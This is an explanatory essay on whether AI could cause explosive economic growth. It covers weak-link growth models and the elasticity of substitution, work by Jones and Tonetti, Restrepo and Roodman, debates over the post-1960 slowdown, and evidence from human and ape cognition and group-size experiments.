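Kremer's model has a ceiling because nobody can do a task better than perfectly. Growth models mostly deal with quantities, which have no such ceiling, so the limit has to come from how poorly one task replaces another. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this. At σ = 0, the economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions, like the essays and buildings above. When σ is above 1, it can do without any one task. When σ is between 0 and 1, doing more of the other tasks can partly make up for a shortage of one, but can never replace it entirely.

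The standard way to combine the tasks Y₁, Y₂ and so on into total output Y is

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

This is easiest to follow at σ = 0.5, where both exponents equal −1. With two tasks, the equation becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂. If the economy does 2 units of each, 1/Y = 1/2 + 1/2, so output is 1. If machines do 100 times as much of the first task, output rises to 1.98. As the amount of the first task grows without limit, output approaches 2, the amount of the second task.

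An earlier model, by Joseph Zeira in 1998, in effect set σ at 1. In that model, automation raises capital's share of national income, α, and output per person grows in the long run at g/(1 − α), where g is the rate at which methods improve. If g is 1 percent and automation raises capital's share from one third to two thirds, growth doubles from 1.5 to 3 percent. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that this fits history poorly, because firms have been automating since the Industrial Revolution, yet growth and capital's share of income were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

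They solved this by setting σ below 1. Making each good takes one unit of labour or, once someone has automated it, one unit of capital. Automating more goods still raises capital's share. But as capital accumulates, automated goods become cheap, and because they are poor substitutes for everything else, people spend a smaller part of their income on them. This lowers capital's share, and the two effects can balance.

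In one of their examples, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, and the economy grows at a steady rate. Capital's share of income rises to about a third and stays there, so workers still earn two thirds even as the share of tasks they perform shrinks toward zero. Aghion and colleagues explain that labour keeps its share because the tasks people still do are essential and expensive.

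Growth in this example comes from concentrating the same workforce on fewer and fewer tasks. The long-run growth rate is the fraction of remaining tasks that firms automate each year, divided by 1 − σ. At σ = 0.3, growth of 2 percent a year requires firms to automate about 1.4 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Growth of 30 percent requires them to automate about 18 percent each year and build enough machines to do the work. A large but gradual wave of automation can therefore fit easily within today's growth rates. Anyone who expects explosive growth has to explain why automation would speed up about thirteenfold or soon reach the last task.

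*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the model more realistic by giving machines and workers their own productivity at every task. Both productivities can change over time, and a firm switches to machines when they become cheaper. Workers and machines are therefore substitutes within a task, while the tasks remain complements. Better computers raise the productivity of tasks that computers already do. Workers at other tasks may then earn more, but only because their work has become scarcer relative to everything else.

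### What infinite productivity is worth

Suppose AI made some group of tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed. To find the gain in output, Jones and Tonetti use the share s of total costs that currently goes to those tasks. In a competitive market, this equals the group's share of the sum inside the brackets of the equation above. (In the example with two tasks, each contributes a half to a sum of 1, and each earns half of all income.)

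When the group's output becomes infinite, its term in the sum falls to zero, because the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. A fraction 1 − s of the sum is left. Total output is the sum raised to the power σ/(σ−1), so output changes by the factor

(1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's baseline, infinitely productive software would raise output by 0.9 percent. Even at σ = 0.5, the gain would be 2 percent.

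Their bolder example is cognitive work. Labour earns about two thirds of national income, and they suppose that AI automates half of all labour, so s is one third. At σ = 0.3, output rises by about 19 percent (they report 18). The table gives the factor by which output rises for several values of s and σ.

| Share of costs where productivity becomes infinite | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
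|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95 percent | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99 percent | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million |

At σ = 1 the gain has no limit, even if AI perfects only one small task. Conversable Economist reports a calculation by Charles Jones in which cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and replacing all of it raises output by 19 percent. This matches the table's figure for σ = 0.2.

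The figures for 95 percent are the most striking, because AI that can do that share of tasks is close to what many people mean by transformative AI. If all tasks carry equal weight, infinite productivity at 95 percent of them multiplies output by only 3.6 at σ = 0.3. Spread over 30 years, this one-time rise would add a little over 4 percentage points a year to growth.

However, the formula holds the remaining tasks fixed, as if the workers whose tasks disappeared did no other work. In the example of cognitive work, half the workforce becomes available for other tasks. If all of them moved into the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the same equation would give a gain of about 48 percent instead of 19.

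In the larger example, if people had been doing all the tasks and then moved into the last 5 percent, each remaining task would get 20 times as many workers, and output would rise 72-fold instead of 3.6-fold. Over 20 years that would mean growth of about 24 percent a year, not far below the usual threshold for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti include this concentration of labour in the rest of their model, and it also drives growth in the example of Aghion and colleagues. The small numbers in the table are therefore best read as the gain before anyone changes jobs. Real economies would probably fall in between, since an accountant may take years to become an electrician and may never do the job well.

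The calculation for software is also limited because the 2 percent share covers only the tasks that software does now. If nearly free software also allowed machines to drive lorries or design drugs, those tasks would join the automated group, and s would be much larger. The formula shows that perfecting what computers already do is worth little, but it cannot predict how many more tasks they will take over.

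### Three long-run outcomes

Long-run growth depends on the last few tasks left to people. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which machines can never do 5 percent of tasks, however much they improve at the rest. Output rises a great deal as machines improve, but growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. In their simulations they assume this rate is half a percent a year, so the economy could eventually grow more slowly than it does now, even with extremely capable AI.

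If machines instead become able to do all tasks by some date, labour stops being a weak link. The economy then follows Y = A × K with A still rising, and growth explodes. But growth stays slow permanently if even a small share of tasks can never be automated, so reaching 95 percent automation would be very little evidence of which outcome lay ahead.

The share of tasks done by people could also keep shrinking toward zero without ever reaching it. Jones and Tonetti constructed several examples of this kind, and growth explodes in some and remains finite in others. The example of Aghion and colleagues, in which growth is steady, is a finite case.

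In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy where using machines generates data, which makes the machines better at tasks they already do and allows them to take on new ones. When the economy reaches full automation only in the limit, labour's share of tasks shrinks slowly, as a power of time. Slow automation of the last tasks does not guarantee slow growth, because growth explodes once capital can accumulate, while wages stagnate in the long run.

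*Data-Driven Automation* also describes a force that works against bottlenecks. When tasks are complements, firms direct more capital to the tasks for which they have little data, because scarcity makes those tasks valuable. As firms invest, data on these tasks accumulates. This resembles the growing reward for fixing the last tasks in Kremer's model, though investment does not help with a task that machines cannot learn.

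The weak-link model supports Model 2 only while something essential stays slow, and it does not imply that the slow input is physical. In the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If these cognitive tasks were the last weak links, a machine with better judgement than any person would remove them, and the same equations would support Model 1.

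### Which inputs might stay slow

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, offered one of the clearest lists in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or one more field. Amodei suggested asking in the same way about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much more a project would achieve if the minds working on it were cleverer and nothing else changed. He named five factors that could limit those returns:

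- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for them.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists can have plenty of good theories and still lack the measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only a little further ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits all slow things down.
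- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Although this resembles Model 2, Amodei expects very rapid change. He thinks AI will increasingly find ways around most of these factors, for instance by designing laboratory experiments that replace slower ones on animals or people. He guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. That roughly tenfold speedup would be large enough to transform medicine, but far smaller than the speedup in a model where growth heads toward infinity.

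In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu divide the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. Physical capabilities let people affect the world, and intelligence lets them do it well, so each sector needs the other. AI can expand the intelligence sector as fast as computing grows, but physical capital and labour grow much more slowly. They conclude that the returns to additional intelligence level off no matter how quickly AI improves.

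This is Model 2 in its purest mathematical form. It depends on the physical sector staying slow even when intelligence is abundant. A proponent of Model 1 would reply that the best use of abundant intelligence is to design robots and factories that expand the physical sector. Dividing the economy into two sectors cannot settle this disagreement, because the division assumes the difference in speed.

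Weak links also matter inside research. The Gradient gives the example of a project made up of summarising papers and moving fluids between test tubes. If AI does all the summarising, somebody still has to move the fluids before there is a new paper to write. Benjamin Jones (2025) studies such limits using each task's share of research costs, much as Jones and Tonetti do for the whole economy. If AI performed infinitely well on tasks that make up half of research costs, the formula at σ = 0.3 would give only 35 percent more research.

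AI research could run into the same problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if the set of tasks only people can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks make up a growing part of the effective cost of research and eventually determine how fast it progresses. This qualifies the earlier account of a software explosion, which assumes that AI systems already do all the research.

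The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in The Gradient, compares invention to a class project in which nobody may leave until every student has finished. In his view, automating only part of invention produces no acceleration at all. That seems too strong as a general claim. It fits cases where some tasks are never automated, but in the model by Davidson and colleagues, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts with Jones and Tonetti's, fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks.

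Some people expect the last weak link to be checking AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99 percent of the work, essential human oversight of the remaining 1 percent would prevent a singularity. Whether this limit lasts depends partly on what people choose. A company may keep an engineer to approve each bridge design because machines make errors that only people catch, or because the law requires a signature. The first reason disappears if machines become better at catching errors. The legal requirement could remain for decades after that, or a government could repeal it quickly.

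Putting ideas into practice may be slower still. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in 2025 that implementation holds many projects back more than a shortage of intelligence does. An essay in The Gradient from about 2023 gives the example of London Underground drivers, who earn close to twice the national median even though the technology to replace them wholly or partly has existed for decades. Much of what the essay says about the limits of AI is now out of date, but its point about needing permission to automate doesn't depend on how capable AI is.

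Some evidence for this view comes from *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank. It describes a study by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who followed American firms over more than four decades. They found that firms now get, if anything, more ideas per dollar of research and turn ideas into growth about as well as before. Other trends, common to all firms, have pulled growth down. EIG suggests these may include a slower spread of good methods from leading firms to the rest, slower growth in the labour supply, and regulation that protects established companies.

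If that is right, many new ideas from AI might raise growth less than simple models imply. But Fort and colleagues did not identify the other trends, so EIG's list is guesswork. One reader of the article also pointed out that AI systems can copy all their knowledge to one another in seconds, which would remove at least part of the problem of spreading knowledge. Delays in adoption seem harder to remove, because copying a method is easier than persuading a hospital to adopt it.

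The inputs on these lists would limit growth for very different lengths of time. The speed of light is a permanent limit, but it does not hold back a factory. Cell cultures and clinical trials are slow now, but better methods could shorten many of them. Land is fixed in supply, though people can use it more intensively. Under Model 2, growth could stay near today's rate for another 20 or 30 years without a permanent bottleneck, provided there are enough slow inputs that when one stops limiting growth, another does so before growth can take off.

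### Redesigning or dropping the slow task

If a task is slow, people can find another method or stop doing it. Critics of weak-link models think this makes the models too pessimistic.

Jones and Tonetti use a fixed list of tasks, so each task must be something people have always done, such as tilling soil. The method can change completely, from manual labour to an ox and plough to a satellite-guided tractor, and they count each new method as an increase in productivity at the same task. Their model therefore already includes much of what people call redesign.

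This makes the definition of a task important. Shipping containers made "loading crates by hand" unnecessary, but the broader task of "moving goods from ship to lorry" survived and became far more productive. Narrow tasks are easy to replace, so σ between them is probably high, while broad needs such as food, shelter and transport cannot substitute for one another. An argument for slow growth is therefore weaker if the bottleneck it relies on is a narrow task rather than a broad need.

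Dropping a task is harder to model, because a σ below 1 makes every task essential by assumption. The economist Pascual Restrepo dealt with this in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) by separating essential work, which he calls bottleneck work, from work the economy could grow without. As *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) restates his definition, a task is a bottleneck if, on every path where output grows without limit, either the amount of the task or the value of a little more of it also grows without limit. A task is dispensable if output can grow forever while the amount of the task stays fixed and the value of an extra unit stays limited.

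Electrical wiring is a plausible example of essential work, since new factories and data centres all need it. Professional sport is probably dispensable, because a steel industry could grow a thousandfold without more football matches. Both are on Jones and Tonetti's list of tasks that people might still do for several decades, along with running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and helping a confused elderly patient with dementia at night. Restrepo's distinction implies that these tasks should count very differently in a growth forecast.

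Restrepo assumes that AI can do any kind of work with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. In his model, the economy eventually automates all essential work, though it may leave some dispensable work to people. Output then grows in line with computing power, and labour's share of income falls toward zero. His result supports the critics only if machines can eventually do every essential task.

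*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* changes that assumption. Its title refers to the observation that machines often struggle with physical skills that people find easy, such as walking or handling objects. If automating at least one essential physical task would take infinite computing power, people keep doing that task however many computers there are. If computing power has an upper limit, people may keep doing such a task just because automating it takes a very large amount. An infinite requirement seems a strong assumption, since human bodies already do this work using ordinary matter and energy. A very large requirement that lasts a few decades is much easier to believe, and may be all that Model 2 needs.

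Whether essential inputs hold growth back also depends on how economists measure growth. They weight each good by how much people spend on it. Suppose machines could double factory output every month, but people spent nearly all their income on care, teaching and live performance by other people. Measured growth could then be slow even though industrial production was exploding. Such services are dispensable for machines building more machines, but much less so for raising living standards as people themselves value them. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same events but disagree about whether to call them explosive growth.

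Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning directly to Jones and Tonetti. It argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, so growth depends on when general-purpose robots arrive. The author expects robots to match a typical person at general labour around the end of this decade, and the economy to be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. In this view, industry would expand just as fast even if dementia care or sport could not be automated.

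The argument is right that human labour would stop being the constraint in that case. The forecast for robots is less certain, because it relies heavily on AI progressing as rapidly at physical tasks as it has at cognitive ones, and Kording and Marinescu's division into two sectors calls that into question. The value of σ would also still matter. Bayesian Investor expects some weak links to remain after 2030, with energy as the main example, and a shortage of energy would limit output through the same equation as a shortage of workers. That limit would last only until robots had built enough power stations.

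## The long record of economic growth

World economic growth has sped up greatly over the last ten thousand years but slowed over the last sixty. People who expect explosive growth tend to start from the long acceleration, while Vinding relies on the recent slowdown. The data for the long record are much poorer because nobody measured growth for most of that period.

### Estimating output in 5000 BC

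Gross world product is the output of the whole world economy. To estimate it for the distant past, researchers multiply a guess at population by a guess at income per person. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people who each produce $400 worth of goods a year in 1990 prices, the historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. That makes $1.6 billion, compared with about $74 trillion in 2019.

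Using one income figure for thousands of years is fairly reasonable because most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800. Output rose mainly because population did. Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor tested this idea for the years 1 to 1500 and found that better technology and more productive land made countries more densely populated but had no significant effect on living standards.

The population figures are rough too. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates many researchers use, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." One database gives margins of error of 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC.

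Population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC are close to guesswork. Several studies use three estimates by the ecologist Edward Deevey. Hanson (2000) pointed out that Deevey cited no sources for them and that they never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Hanson replaced them, partly with a figure of half a million people from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, but that figure may be even less reliable. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) multiplied Weiss's own inputs (34.5 million square kilometres and 0.28 people per square kilometre) and got 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss was quick to assume that his own paper contained an error.

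The data points are also far apart, with 5,000 years between Roodman's first two and nine years between his last two. A sixty-year slump in the Bronze Age would not appear in the series, so the data can show the direction of growth over millennia but not how smooth the path was.

### More people, more ideas

The standard explanation for the long acceleration comes from Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which combines two assumptions. The first is that many people can use the same idea at once, so a larger population produces more ideas for everyone. The second is that better technology leads to a larger population rather than higher incomes. Together they imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size. If population doubles, its growth rate doubles too.

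Kremer found that this held over most of history. He also compared societies that had no technological contact, such as those of Eurasia, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania after rising seas had separated them. Those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth. The comparison covers only a handful of societies, which also differed in climate, crops and animals. Still, it is useful because it doesn't depend on the exact path of the long-run population data.

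Roodman gives an example of how such a loop accelerates. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, each input rises by 4 units in the next generation, from 2 to 6. The inputs have tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36.

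In Kremer's account, growth speeds up because the population grows, even if people are no more intelligent than their ancestors. So the long acceleration, even if it is real, gives little support to Model 1. It gives more support to the idea that growth would explode if firms could manufacture workers.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, last revised in 2000) describes history as a few long periods of steady growth with rare jumps between them. For reference, it places the growth of animal brains before the human periods.

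| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times faster |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times faster |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times faster |

If the next jump were as large as one of these three, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, an estimate Hanson called "remarkably precise."

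The precision of the predicted doubling time depends on how he joined the periods. In the version above, he let the economy pass gradually from one mode to the next, and the average error was 1.7 percent. When he instead added four exponential curves, the fit was almost as good, with an error of 1.8 percent, but the next doubling time ranged from 18 days to four years. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, which is below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

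The recent past also fits Hanson's model badly. Its industrial doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12 percent a year, but the economy was doubling only about every 15 years when he wrote. He explained the gap by saying the industrial mode was still taking over. Growth should therefore have risen since 2000, but it hasn't. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996.

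Hanson suggests spotting a new growth mode early by looking for a small part of the economy that already grows at the new speed. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled every 15 years or so since about 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. But he adds that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. A boom in one industry, such as computing, is therefore weak evidence of a new mode.

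### A curve that reaches infinity

Roodman replaced the separate modes with one equation. If y is gross world product, its growth rate is roughly

growth rate of y = s × y^B

where s is a constant. His full version adds a small rate of decay and random shocks, so that a plague or an early invention can change everything that follows. If B is 0, growth is steady. If B is above 0, a bigger economy grows faster. Fitting the equation to the years since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, give or take 0.05. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

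Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke. Annual population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since halved. Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. In his model, the chance that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69.

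That last figure assumes the equation is right, so it leaves out the most likely source of error in the forecast, which is the equation itself. The forecast date is fairly stable. Adding earlier data, or using annual figures instead of one per decade after 1950, gives dates from 2041 to about 2060. Raising or lowering all the historical estimates by their margins of error gives dates only from 2043 to 2050. The same equation does much worse on income per person, where the median simulated path explodes by 6600 BC.

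Without the decay and the shocks, the growth rate in any year is 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left until the explosion. With B at 0.55 and the explosion in 2047, growth would have been about 2.1 percent in 1960 and 6.5 percent in 2019, and would pass 30 percent around 2040. Actual growth was above 5 percent in the 1960s and about 3 percent in the 2010s. The curve roughly matches the level of output in 2019 because actual growth was far above the curve's growth rate in the mid-twentieth century and has been far below it lately.

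Roodman reports this weakness himself. He refitted the model at each date using only earlier data and checked how unusual the next observation was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulated histories, so the industrial revolution looks like a break with the past. All four observations since 1990 were low compared with the simulations.

Roodman still thinks the model deserves attention, because economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than steady growth. In the textbook models, growth is steady because economists assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever happens to the economy. When Roodman let output be invested in technology and every other input, his model economies either exploded or decayed. He takes the infinite output in the model as a sign that the human economy is unstable in both directions, not as a forecast.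 In one simulation, growth uses up natural resources and output collapses.

But the theoretical argument rules out weak links by assumption, because Roodman's production equation sets σ, the elasticity of substitution, at 1.

### The slowdown since 1960

Vinding's main historical evidence is that the world economy grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s and by about 3 percent in the 2010s. World Bank data support both numbers, with growth averaging a little over 5 percent in the 1960s, about 4 percent in the 1970s and close to 3 percent in each of the next four decades. Most of the decline was over by 1990, although Vinding calls it steady. His later average for 2015 to 2022, which includes the pandemic, is 2.65 percent.

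The size of the fall in growth depends on how one combines the output of different countries. The World Bank's usual series converts national output at market exchange rates, which gives relatively little weight to poorer countries such as India. Roodman's figures adjust for price differences between countries and show output doubling between 2000 and 2019, or growing by about 3.7 percent a year. By that measure, growth has slowed less since the 1960s.

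Vinding thinks the slowdown has no precedent. World output has doubled about three times since 1960, and he says every earlier set of three doublings left the economy growing faster than before. The three doublings before the industrial revolution, for example, lasted from about 600 BC to 1715. He concedes the old estimates are unreliable, but doubts that better ones would change the pattern, since three doublings once took so long that people had plenty of time to get better at producing things.

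This is a good objection to Roodman's curve. In that model, growth depends on the size of the economy, so doublings of the economy are the right unit, and three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate. Instead, the rate fell by about 40 percent, according to World Bank figures. The objection is weaker against a future explosion in growth, because the 1960s were an exceptional starting point and something specific may have interrupted the acceleration.

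### Did slower population growth break the loop?

Population is the obvious candidate explanation. Kremer's loop needs extra output to support more people, but families in richer countries began to have fewer children, and extra output raised living standards instead. The reader who debated Vinding gave this explanation, as does the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 exchange with Matt Clancy. Besiroglu adds that biology limits population growth to a few percent a year in any case. AI systems that could do the work of researchers would restart the loop.

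The timing fits, since population growth and economic growth both peaked in the 1960s. Population growth has since dropped by about one percentage point, which directly accounts for nearly half of the decline in economic growth in the World Bank's figures. The rest comes from slower growth in output per person, which is harder to attribute to falling birth rates because the number of researchers kept rising quickly.

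Vinding makes a similar reply. He agrees that population matters, but says innovation per person has also fallen, even though computers have been extending human thought since about 1950. His graph shows a fivefold drop, based on a history of science that Isaac Asimov published in 1993. The reader pointed out that Asimov may have missed recent discoveries whose importance was not yet clear, and that the drop began around 1900, long before growth slowed. The reader still considered falling innovation per person the strongest challenge to his own view.

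Better evidence comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research productivity by dividing a growth rate by the number of researchers needed to achieve it. If raising crop yields by 2 percent a year once took 1,000 researchers and now takes 2,000, research productivity has halved. To count researchers consistently, they divided research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

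The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It held for decades, but by the mid-2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research effort rose about 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of about 41.

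These results seem to conflict with Fort and colleagues' finding that American firms get, if anything, more ideas per dollar of research, but the studies measure different things. Bloom and colleagues count the growth that follows from research, so anything that stops good ideas from spreading through the economy would show up as lower research productivity.

Roodman notes that their estimate for the whole economy corresponds to a φ of about −2.1 in the idea production function, or about −3 if one deflates research spending by consumer prices instead of wages. Such values would stall a software explosion, but in his worked example, where output is reinvested in every input, the economy can still explode if φ is above −9. This weakens Vinding's reply, because a fall in innovation per head need not stop growth if the number of researchers can rise fast enough.

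He also replies that much past growth came from improvements nobody can repeat. He cites Charles Jones, who attributes only about 20 percent of American growth since the 1950s to rising population and most of the rest to one-off gains, such as moving people into jobs that suit them better. Once those gains run out, growth should slow further unless something replaces them.

### How close technology is to physical limits

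Vinding also argues that many technologies have little room left to improve. He quotes the physicist Tom Murphy, who observed that electric motors, pumps, battery charging, hydroelectric power and power transmission are often around 90 percent efficient. If a motor wastes 10 percent of its energy, even a perfect design could deliver only about 11 percent more power from the same supply. Signals already cross the Earth at close to the speed of light. Solar cells have become more than 40 times as efficient since the late 1800s, and Vinding thinks their efficiency could at most double from its current level.

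One commenter called Murphy's list "seriously cherry picked" and gave heat pumps as a counterexample. A heat pump moves heat from cold air outside into a warm room, and its performance is the heat it delivers per unit of electricity. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, the physical limit is about 30, while current heat pumps reach about 4. The commenter added that a typical field turns only 0.1 percent of sunlight into food, and that rock-crushing machines are about 1 percent efficient.

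Vinding replied that he had never claimed Murphy's examples were typical. Neither list provides much evidence about the economy as a whole, because that would require knowing how much people spend on each technology and how close a practical machine could get to its limit. A perfect heat pump would cut the electricity needed for heating by more than 85 percent, but heating is a small part of what people buy.

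The reader who had debated Vinding objected that progress usually comes from new technologies, so limits on existing ones matter less. For example, lighting a modern city required electric lights rather than better candles. People could also build more machines without improving each one, though Vinding's point about the rising cost of expansion applies here too. That point is a good reason to expect slower growth, but it doesn't establish how much slower.

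More distant limits are a weaker argument against an explosion than they might seem. Vinding cites estimates that information processing will reach ultimate physical limits in less than 250 years if it keeps growing at its current rate. At ten times that rate, it would reach them in under 25 years, which would still be enough time for an enormous explosion.

### No precedent for machines that think in general

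In his exchange with Besiroglu, Clancy points out that American output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for more than a century, through the arrival of electricity, modern chemistry and computers. He notes that people don't usually attribute earlier accelerations in growth to a sudden influx of intelligence. He explains the steady rate with a version of Aghion and colleagues' model in which automation frees people for other tasks, but ideas also get harder to find, so the freed people are just enough to keep growth constant.

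Besiroglu answers that earlier machines each automated a small part of production, often after expensive changes to everything around them, but an AI that could do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once. Clancy doubts it would happen that quickly, and mentions that the computing power behind the largest AI systems had increased 100-million-fold in a decade without any visible effect on economic growth.

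The historical record cannot settle which model is right, because people have always done nearly all the work that requires general thinking. Growth slowed during the computer age, which is evidence against the idea that it rises whenever machines surpass people at some mental skill, but Vinding accepts that one set of skills, such as planning or writing software, might matter far more than the others. If AI takes over general thinking gradually and leaves people some essential tasks, the twentieth century is probably a good guide to future growth. If it leaves them none, the closest parallel would be a workforce that doubles every year or two, and no human population has ever grown nearly that fast.

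## What human cognitive ability has and has not explained

Human brains have changed little since people began farming, so the history of growth cannot show how better brains would affect it. Comparisons between humans and apes, between large and small groups, and between people with different test scores give better evidence, but none includes a mind far above the human range.

### Humans and apes

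The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The two species shared an ancestor about six or seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards, but only humans build cities. Supporters of Model 1 often conclude that a modest improvement in a brain can enormously increase what an animal achieves, and that a machine as far above people as people are above chimpanzees would bring a similar jump. Yudkowsky's case for high returns to cognition relies partly on the same evolutionary record.

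Vinding replies that the timing doesn't fit. People with roughly today's brains lived for tens of thousands of years with almost no economic growth, and some groups more than 20,000 years ago may have had brains 15 to 20 percent larger than the present average. Tools and culture changed over that period, but brains did not. He draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance to learning from one another. Something like a kayak takes generations to develop, with each generation copying what earlier ones worked out and occasionally improving it. Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna call a society a "collective brain", which produces more new ideas when it has more members, better connections between them and more accurate copying.

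An experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), which gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, supports part of this. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but far better on social tasks such as learning from a demonstration. However, two-year-olds are a poor guide to adult reasoning, and adults reason much better than chimpanzees.

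Vinding's argument shows that better brains did not cause the growth of the last 20,000 years, but it does not rule out that better brains would cause growth. An input that hardly varied cannot explain a change, however much it matters. For example, a factory that has used the same engine for decades may have grown recently only because of new tools, while the engine may still limit its growth.

Learning from others also requires a suitable brain. Chimpanzees raised in human homes, surrounded by tools and teachers, have not learned to talk or to make those tools. Fogarty et al. (2017) used a mathematical model and a simulation to study why human culture began to accumulate, and concluded that researchers need to separate the effects of culture, genes and population. Plausibly, brains had to pass a threshold, after which accumulated knowledge accounted for most further progress. An AI system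 trained on human writing starts with much of that knowledge. We don't know whether there is another threshold above the human level, and we can't find out by comparing humans with apes.

### Do larger groups make better tools?

If Henrich is right, larger groups should be better at preserving and improving difficult skills. *Bigger groups make better tools*, from Science News Explores, describes how Maxime Derex and his team tested this in 2013 with 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video on making an arrowhead or a fishing net, which is harder to make, and then drew one or the other on a computer in each of 15 rounds. A program scored each design by how much food it would catch, and students saw their teammates' designs and scores before trying again.

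Most players began with worse tools than those in the video. In groups of 8 and 16, the final tools were as good as the originals or better. But the groups of 16 did no better than the groups of 8, so the benefit of extra members may level off quickly, at least in a laboratory.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and claimed that larger groups had in fact done worse. *Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimated that a person working alone had a 20 percent chance of still making nets in the final round. If group members acted independently, at least one would still be making nets in 36 percent of pairs, but in 97 percent of groups of 16. A larger group can therefore preserve a skill even if its members are no better at it individually. The individual chance of making nets rose with group size, but the increase was not statistically significant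 (P = 0.11). *Complexity and technological evolution* adds that the experiment tested whether groups could keep a complex technology, not whether they could make technology more complex.

Later results conflict. According to Nature's summary, Muthukrishna and colleagues, like Derex, found that larger groups were better at maintaining and improving skills. People learned image editing from either one predecessor or five, and skills improved much more with five. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment with paper planes in which flight distances improved over the generations only if each person had a single model to copy. With two or four models, people had access to better planes but made no progress. An exploratory analysis suggested that the extra designs had overloaded their working memory.

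If that explanation is correct, individual cognitive ability limits how much people can gain from a larger group. A machine that could compare thousands of designs at once might benefit from the collective brain far more than any person does. This is a point in favour of Model 1, even though critics of Model 1 usually cite this line of research.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

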